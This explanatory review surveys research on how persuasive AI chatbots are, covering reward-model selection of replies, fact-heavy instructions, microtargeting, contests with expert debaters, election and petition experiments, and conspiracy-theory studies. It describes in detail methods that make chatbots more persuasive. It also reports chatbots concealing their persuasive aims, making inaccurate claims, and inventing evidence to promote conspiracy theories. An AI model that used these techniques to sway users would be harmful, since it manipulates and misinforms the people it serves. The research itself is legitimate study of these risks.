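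Linch expects that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, though by December 2026 Linch thought it somewhat less likely that this would happen before AI research was fully automated. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes one way AI might become that persuasive without trickery. As Democratic leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade. He found exchanges that gave senators assignments they preferred, and gained influence over them in return. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could arrange far more such deals.

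If Binder is right, scarce attention would not limit such an AI, because people would come to it for the deals. They could also accept an offer that benefits them without changing any firm opinion. Binder allows that competing AIs could limit the power any one of them gained, but doubts that the competition would stay even. So far, this forecast is supported by a historical analogy but no experiments.

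### The questions in dispute

The critics, the developers and the sceptics disagree on eight questions that evidence can help to settle:

1. What makes a chatbot persuasive? If the cause is something that also makes it useful, such as a good command of facts, developers will find it hard to remove one without the other.
2. Do chatbots persuade better than skilled people, and how long does the effect last? A large effect that fades in a week matters little to an election two months away.
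3. Do false claims persuade as well as true ones? If they do, a dishonest campaign gives up nothing by lying.
4. Do chatbots change the views of people who use them for everyday tasks? Much of the sceptics' case depends on the answer.
5. Do chatbots win propagandists a larger audience, or only save them money? And how often do chatbots repeat propaganda to people who asked an innocent question?
6. How often do chatbots steer users toward harmful choices? Small effects on public opinion would be no comfort to someone who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice.
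7. What did developers know before release, and what did they do about it? Iterative deployment can excuse a failure that nobody foresaw, but not so easily one that the company's own staff had described.
8. Which safeguards work, and what does the law require? Developers say that experience makes safeguards better, and four years of mass use should be long enough to check.

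## What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much of the evidence on this question comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025. British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and national security. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

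The study had 42,357 participants, going by accounts on the recruitment site Prolific. Many of them took part in more than one of its three experiments, which had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, or 76,977 in all. Both totals are in the study's own paper, and later reports use one or the other. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives nearly 77,000, while others give about 42,000.

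### Size and post-training

Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. The researchers measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model to predict text. Ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation. The evidence is clearest among open models, which anyone can download, because the researchers could give them all the same post-training. Size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

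Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The version from August 2024 moved opinions by 8.6 points and the one from March 2025 by 11.8, though they are probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Based on the trend across all the models, a developer would need more than 100 times as much compute to match the gain between the two GPT-4o versions. Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI changed or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

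The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Using a reward model to choose each reply added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

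The method works like this:

1. People rate their opinions before and after talking with a chatbot.
2. The researchers train a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations. It learns to read part of a conversation and predict how persuasive the outcome will be.
3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafts 12 different replies to the user's latest message (20 in the third experiment).
4. The reward model scores every draft, and the software sends the user the one with the highest score.
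5. The user answers, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4.

This makes the chatbot more persuasive without further training, because its drafts vary in quality and the user sees only the one that scored best. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft. The gain is smaller in practice because real reward models make mistakes, and it also shrinks if the drafts are similar. The researchers suggest that their reward model added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models because those models may answer more consistently.

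The smallest model tested, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, gained the most. Its effect rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This was similar to the 8.6 points scored by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same experiment, but well below the March 2025 version's score. Llama's 405-billion-parameter version started from a higher level and gained 28%.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. They are probably right, but their experiment doesn't show that someone could do this cheaply from scratch. Their small model depended on a reward model made from GPT-4o and on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The researchers have withheld the raw conversations for privacy reasons, so a propagandist would have to collect similar data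 or find a substitute. But anyone with a good reward model can attach it to almost any chatbot.

A smaller experiment got different results from the two kinds of training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Supervised training on persuasive writing made an eight-billion-parameter model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two texts added almost nothing, but each group had only about 170 people, too few to detect a small gain. This further training also differs from choosing the best of 12 replies in a live conversation. The studies differ on which method works, but in both, extra training made a small open model more persuasive.

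### Instructions and the number of claims

Telling a chatbot how to argue can work about as well as using the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific instructions. The changes in effect below are averages across the experiments, and the claim counts come from the second experiment.

| Instruction | Change in effect (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
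|---|---|---|
| Give lots of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 9.1 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 6.5 |
| Argue as politicians do in a debate | +1.26 | 6.6 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 6.1 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (the basic instruction) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 3.5 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.2 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.5 |

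Instructing the chatbot to give facts raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, an increase of 27%. The least effective instructions come from research on how people persuade each other, and may suit human canvassers better than chatbots.

From these results, the researchers concluded that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They measured this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation, such as "rents in the city rose by 8% last year". GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the researchers could attribute to their choice of model, training and instructions.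 They found the same pattern when they replaced the counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

The account also helps explain why conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. The messages were 200 words long, so the chatbots in conversation had several times as much room for facts, and they could also answer objections. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but that study was much smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of a few points.

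*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that chatbots were still persuasive when researchers described them as experts, implying that they were human, or made them sound more human. This also suggests that people were persuaded by the arguments rather than by who they thought was making them.

Still, the Science study did not establish that adding claims causes persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, and an instruction to tell stories changes a chatbot's tone and structure as well as its number of facts. Some results also don't fit the simple theory that more claims make a chatbot more persuasive. Chatbots told to show that other people agree made nearly twice as many claims as those given the basic instruction but were no more persuasive. In the third experiment, they made almost three times as many claims and were slightly less persuasive.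 A poll result counts as a claim, but it gives people no information about whether a policy works, so the kind of claim must matter too.

If a chatbot's main advantage is how much it can write, it should lose some of that advantage when limited to human writing speed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026.

### A challenge from newer models

The strongest evidence against the claim-density account comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models, using the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to give facts. Overall, the instruction made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people supporting a policy from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The GPT-5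 estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the earlier experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7.

The researchers then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Heavy use of sources, evidence and numbers had no relationship with persuasion. Suggesting that the user do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative, had the strongest relationship. GPT-5 made these suggestions most often when it had no instruction to concentrate on facts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a correlation, since a chatbot might suggest a petition because the user already sounds convinced.

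They used only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, both long debated in America. Facts may persuade people more on issues they know little about, such as some of the 707 British positions. Newer models may also supply plenty of facts without being told to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.01 checkable claims per message from a recent model, against 0.70 in the Science study, although it did not compare the models under identical conditions. That could explain why asking for more facts no longer helps, but not why it made GPT-5 so much less persuasive. This evidence suggests that supplying facts makes chatbots more persuasive up to a point, and that the best instruction depends on the model.

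### More persuasion, less accuracy

Most of the claims in the Science study were true or nearly true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate all 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. The ratings closely matched those of human fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When instructed to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share it got right fell from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor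 but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

The researchers also looked for the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations most likely to persuade, then checked how far people's views had moved. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and it reached 26.1 among people who had started out disagreeing. The chatbots in these conversations made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

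The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. The researchers told one chatbot, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. That test is weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more useful analysis compared all the combinations of model, training and instructions, and separated the number of inaccurate claims from the total. In the third experiment, an extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and an extra inaccurate one with almost none. Inaccuracy did not make the chatbots more persuasive in any experiment once the researchers had allowed for the number of claims.

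Errors probably increase because a chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation soon runs out of facts it can state reliably. Explicit instructions to stay truthful may not prevent this, since Nature Asia (2025) reports that chatbots in a companion study spread inaccuracies despite such instructions. Experiments in which chatbots argue for outright falsehoods are a better test of whether lying makes a chatbot less persuasive.

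Accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

### Personal targeting

Many people fear that a chatbot could use personal data to find the argument that will persuade each person, a practice called microtargeting. The fear spread after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had targeted voters this way in the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election.

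Hackenburg and colleagues found that targeting the individual made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They gave some chatbots the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models and reward models on further details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. Personal information added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added a full point. One likely reason is that any chatbot can adapt during the conversation. If a woman says she opposes a new railway because of the noise, the chatbot can talk about noise whether or not it has her profile. The experiment therefore measures only the benefit of knowing more about a person in advance.

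Targeting had looked much more powerful in earlier studies. Dalmiere and colleagues' review of the research reports that Matz and colleagues (2024), in four studies with 1,788 people, found messages personalised by ChatGPT more influential than generic ones. The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of 900 people by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human opponent without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to about 64%. Because the comparison varies both the persuader and the access to personal information, the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over human opponents without that information.

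Other experiments found little or no benefit from targeting. The microtargeted messages that Argyle and colleagues tested were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and reports that large studies found targeting adds little to a strong generic prompt.

Targeting can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, and then an AI assistant argued against it. The arguments were identical for everyone, but some people received explanations fitted to their context, some got a warmer tone, some got both, and some got neither. The assistant was most persuasive with neither. Adding personal context or warmth alone made it less persuasive, though combining them restored the effect.

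*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it remembers a person or has a detailed profile of them. The participants, 992 people, spent five days talking to a Google DeepMind chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered previous conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

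After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the third group, but the group with the questionnaire summaries later became as willing. The instructions to personalise answers may have caused the early difference, rather than a dislike of advice from a machine that seems to know too much about people, because the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day.

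The study also gives some reason to worry about longer use. Over the five days, disclosure of personal information grew faster among people whose chatbot remembered them. The difference was small, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Five days of relationship advice also can't show how years of conversations with a chatbot could affect someone's politics. So far, though, the evidence suggests that a chatbot's persuasiveness comes mostly from good general arguments.

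### What this means for safeguards

Rules that apply only to the largest models would miss small models that use a good reward model, and instructing a chatbot to give facts needs no training. Limits on personal targeting would protect people's privacy, but on these estimates they would leave about 95% of a chatbot's persuasive effect in place. *Personalized to Persuade* recommends that tests of AI persuasion include assistants that aren't tailored to the user.

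A developer can refuse to run a propagandist's chatbot or to train a reward model for one. Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers, so the company could look for similar projects there. Developers lose these controls once the propagandist can do all of this with downloaded models.

Developers also need to test for persuasion after updates, not only when they release a new model. GPT-4o became considerably more persuasive and less accurate between two versions with the same name.

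Training chatbots to be less persuasive would be much harder than making them more accurate, because the facts they supply make them both persuasive and useful. False claims added little or nothing to persuasion in these experiments, so a chatbot that made fewer of them would mislead people less but would probably be just as good at changing their minds.

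## Chatbots against human persuaders, and how long the effect lasts

For several years, research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a review by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models were more persuasive than people by only 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance.

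Newer studies mostly find a clear advantage for AI, probably because they test better models in conversations. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes one of these older studies, in which a model's messages moved readers by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people did. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that models compare better with humans in conversation, but 12 comparisons are too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the model or the topic.

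One of the seven studies, however, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found a chatbot more persuasive than people. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human partners.

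### The contest with experts

A chatbot that persuades better than other survey participants might still lose to a professional. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study that compared chatbots with expert persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged messages with a human or a chatbot (without being told which) for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The chatbots ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and were told to give facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

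The researchers gave the more skilled humans time to prepare and strong reasons to try hard. The effects below are differences from a control group, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
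| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners came from a four-round contest among 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The tournament winners and debaters earned more per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

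The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary people, but still less persuasive than the chatbots. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a debater, moved people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the chatbots. The estimation method pulls extreme results toward the group average, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

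### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The debaters might have lost because they had never faced such an opponent. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. They had been 6.0 points behind the chatbots in the first experiment and were 4.1 points behind in the second. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the chatbots from all three experiments.)

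A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while a chatbot sent 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers made some chatbots wait about 92 seconds before each reply and limited them to about 55 words. These chatbots' lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is the most informative result in the study, because it shows that the AI's advantage came from writing much more in the same sitting rather than from choosing better words. The restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

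Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's lead to the number of checkable claims it made, about 12 per conversation for the restricted chatbots and 37 for the unrestricted ones. But the coached debaters made only about five and still tied with the restricted chatbots, even though the debaters' conversations had fewer turns. The debaters therefore seem to have argued better per claim than the AI.

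Nobody makes a chatbot type slowly outside an experiment, so the tie doesn't mean a human campaigner would match one in practice. But the rules also slowed the humans down. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A volunteer who texts voters for a campaign can paste in a prepared answer with sources, and might lose to a chatbot by less.

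The contest took place entirely in writing, which suits a chatbot better than a canvasser used to talking to people in person. Humans may be more persuasive when people can hear and see them. But the researchers cite earlier experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive, so the difference may be smaller than expected.

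All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Someone who ignores a stranger's arguments about vaccination may listen to a sister or doctor. The study didn't test chatbots against people like them, or against experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

The participants were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. The AI's lead also held in participants' first sessions, and it was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. But all the participants had agreed to take part, and people who would refuse such a conversation might react differently to one.

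### Money and signatures

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for it. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, because the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

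The sums were very small, and people were giving away money they had only just received. Someone who gives up 21 pence of a bonus might still refuse to set up a monthly payment of £10. The experiment also used the model that performed best in the earlier rounds, so a typical chatbot might have raised less.

Chatbots can also get people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing required people to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

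The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. That makes these conversations closer to manipulation than those in the election study below, where participants knew the AI's purpose. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. The same was true across 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment.

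There were so few strategies to compare, and their effects on signing were so similar, that a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But another result suggests that the effects on opinion and on signing are different. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A chatbot can't do much to strengthen the opinion of someone who has long thought the voting system unfair, for example, but it can get her to sign a petition she would otherwise have ignored.

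This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Firm opinions protect people from changing sides, but a campaign that wants its own supporters to sign, donate or vote doesn't need to change their minds. It still has to get their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is the main obstacle, because all eight strategies worked once people were talking.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

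Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than petitions, because most voters already have a view of them. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. The American experiment took place about two months before the 2024 election. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 participants each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

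*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). Vargiu and Nai report that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

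Sceptics would predict the contrast between Trump and psychedelics, because few people have been forming an opinion on psychedelics for eight years, as many have on Trump. The results from Canada and Poland are harder for them to explain, since those were national elections between well-known parties. Voters there may have known less about the individual candidates than Americans knew about Trump, but the experiment wasn't set up to test that.

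David Rand, a senior author of the study, considers such effects large enough to sway a significant share of votes, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That is plausible for a shift of 10 points, but a shift of 3.9 points would change the votes only of people who were already close to undecided. Most Trump voters in the experiment would still have preferred Trump afterwards.

In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A developer that lets its chatbot campaign equally for both sides could still misinform one side's audience more.

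Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements from other experiments with different participants. Chen and colleagues tested the two side by side in August 2025. Their figures are for the share of people who supported a policy, not for average ratings. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points and a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their own earlier study. Adjusted for differences between the participants, the video's effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

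That earlier study had found no clear difference between advertisements and an older version of Claude. Since the same team used nearly the same method both times, the improvement probably comes from the newer models. The chatbots used more words than the advertisements, though, typically 614, which is several times as many as a speaker can fit into a minute. A campaign deciding how to spend its money needs to know which works better in the form voters would encounter, and for that purpose the comparison is fair if voters are willing to stay for the conversation.

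In a second experiment, from November 2025, the effect was 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. In August, Claude had also ranked first and Grok last or nearly last. The differences between adjacent models could be due to chance, but the gap between first and last is probably real, because it appeared on both issues.

The companies' safeguards almost never stopped the models from arguing for one side. Across the two experiments, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a model, Claude, declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both. The models were following researchers' instructions, and nothing in the task was illegal or obviously harmful, so this result is weak evidence of how they would treat a request to deceive voters. It does show that any customer could get them to do ordinary one-sided campaigning.

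### How much remains after months

In the election study, about a third of the effect remained after a month, close to the 36% to 42% that remained in the 2025 British experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants from their own contest. Of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

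Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead to 1.5 points. The confidence interval for the AI ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some effect probably survived. The interval for the humans included zero. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked with a human were as likely to return as those who had talked with a chatbot.

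Together, the studies suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. About 14% of it remained after ten months, whereas a loss of 60% in the first month and 60% of the remainder every month after that would have left almost nothing. This persistence also makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so the following autumn.

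In proportion to its initial size, the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues had another reason to expect it to disappear. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser gave no more than the control group, as far as the researchers could detect.

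If a conversation moves someone by 10 points, perhaps 4 are left a month later and 1 or 2 by the following year. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the final days before an election, when its rivals are also competing for voters' attention.

A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less persuasive from one question to the next, while the human partners did not. But the researchers had Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people good reason to stop trusting it. A chatbot that was usually right, and argued for a cause only now and then, might keep its influence longer.

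## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

The best evidence that persuasive chatbots can move people toward the truth comes from conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often traced these beliefs to emotional needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and doubted that facts could change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier attempts to change believers' minds may have failed because they gave everyone the same general rebuttal, which didn't answer the particular evidence each believer found convincing.

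### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then read the person's reasons and argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in all. A control group talked with it about something else, and everyone in the study knew they were talking to an AI.

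In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. People who heard the rebuttal lost about 20% of their initial belief. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among those who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

In the first experiment, the effect showed no significant fading after ten days or two months, but in the British political experiments less than half of it remained after one month. This may be because a rebuttal gives people a specific fact to remember. For example, someone who learns that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts has a lasting answer to the claim that only explosives could have brought down the World Trade Center.

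In June 2026 *Science* published a warning about the paper. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 originally reported, and the effect is still about 20% and still present after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

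Similar conversations have worked on more politically charged beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A conversation that answered each person's own claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to their values as well made no significant difference. ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a study in which short conversations reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging.

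Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that this persuasiveness is good. But the chatbots in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory. They may have succeeded because the truth has better evidence behind it, in which case a chatbot arguing for a falsehood should do worse. Or they may have succeeded because they can produce more evidence than anyone can check in eight minutes, in which case it should do about as well.

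### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. By their fact-check, 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true.

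In three of the four experiments, the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence for whichever side they argued. One of these used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, another used GPT-4o as OpenAI normally supplied it, and the third compared newer models from four companies with their normal safeguards. In the remaining experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments. The table leaves out one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, because it mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory.

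| Chatbot | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

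The experiments had no control group, so these are changes from each person's first rating. The lack of a control group probably makes little difference, because control groups in earlier experiments barely changed their beliefs.

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at debunking conspiracy theories and Claude was better at promoting them.

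Debunking a theory produced large changes in belief more often than promoting it did, a difference that averages don't show. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuades many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking leads a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because the average starting belief was 55 and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

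### False conclusions from true claims

The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. When promoting theories, Gemini had more than twice Claude's percentage of false claims but raised belief less. This comparison is weak on its own, because Gemini also declined to argue for the theory more often and the models differ in many other ways. But it fits the Science study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which extra inaccurate claims added little or nothing to persuasion.

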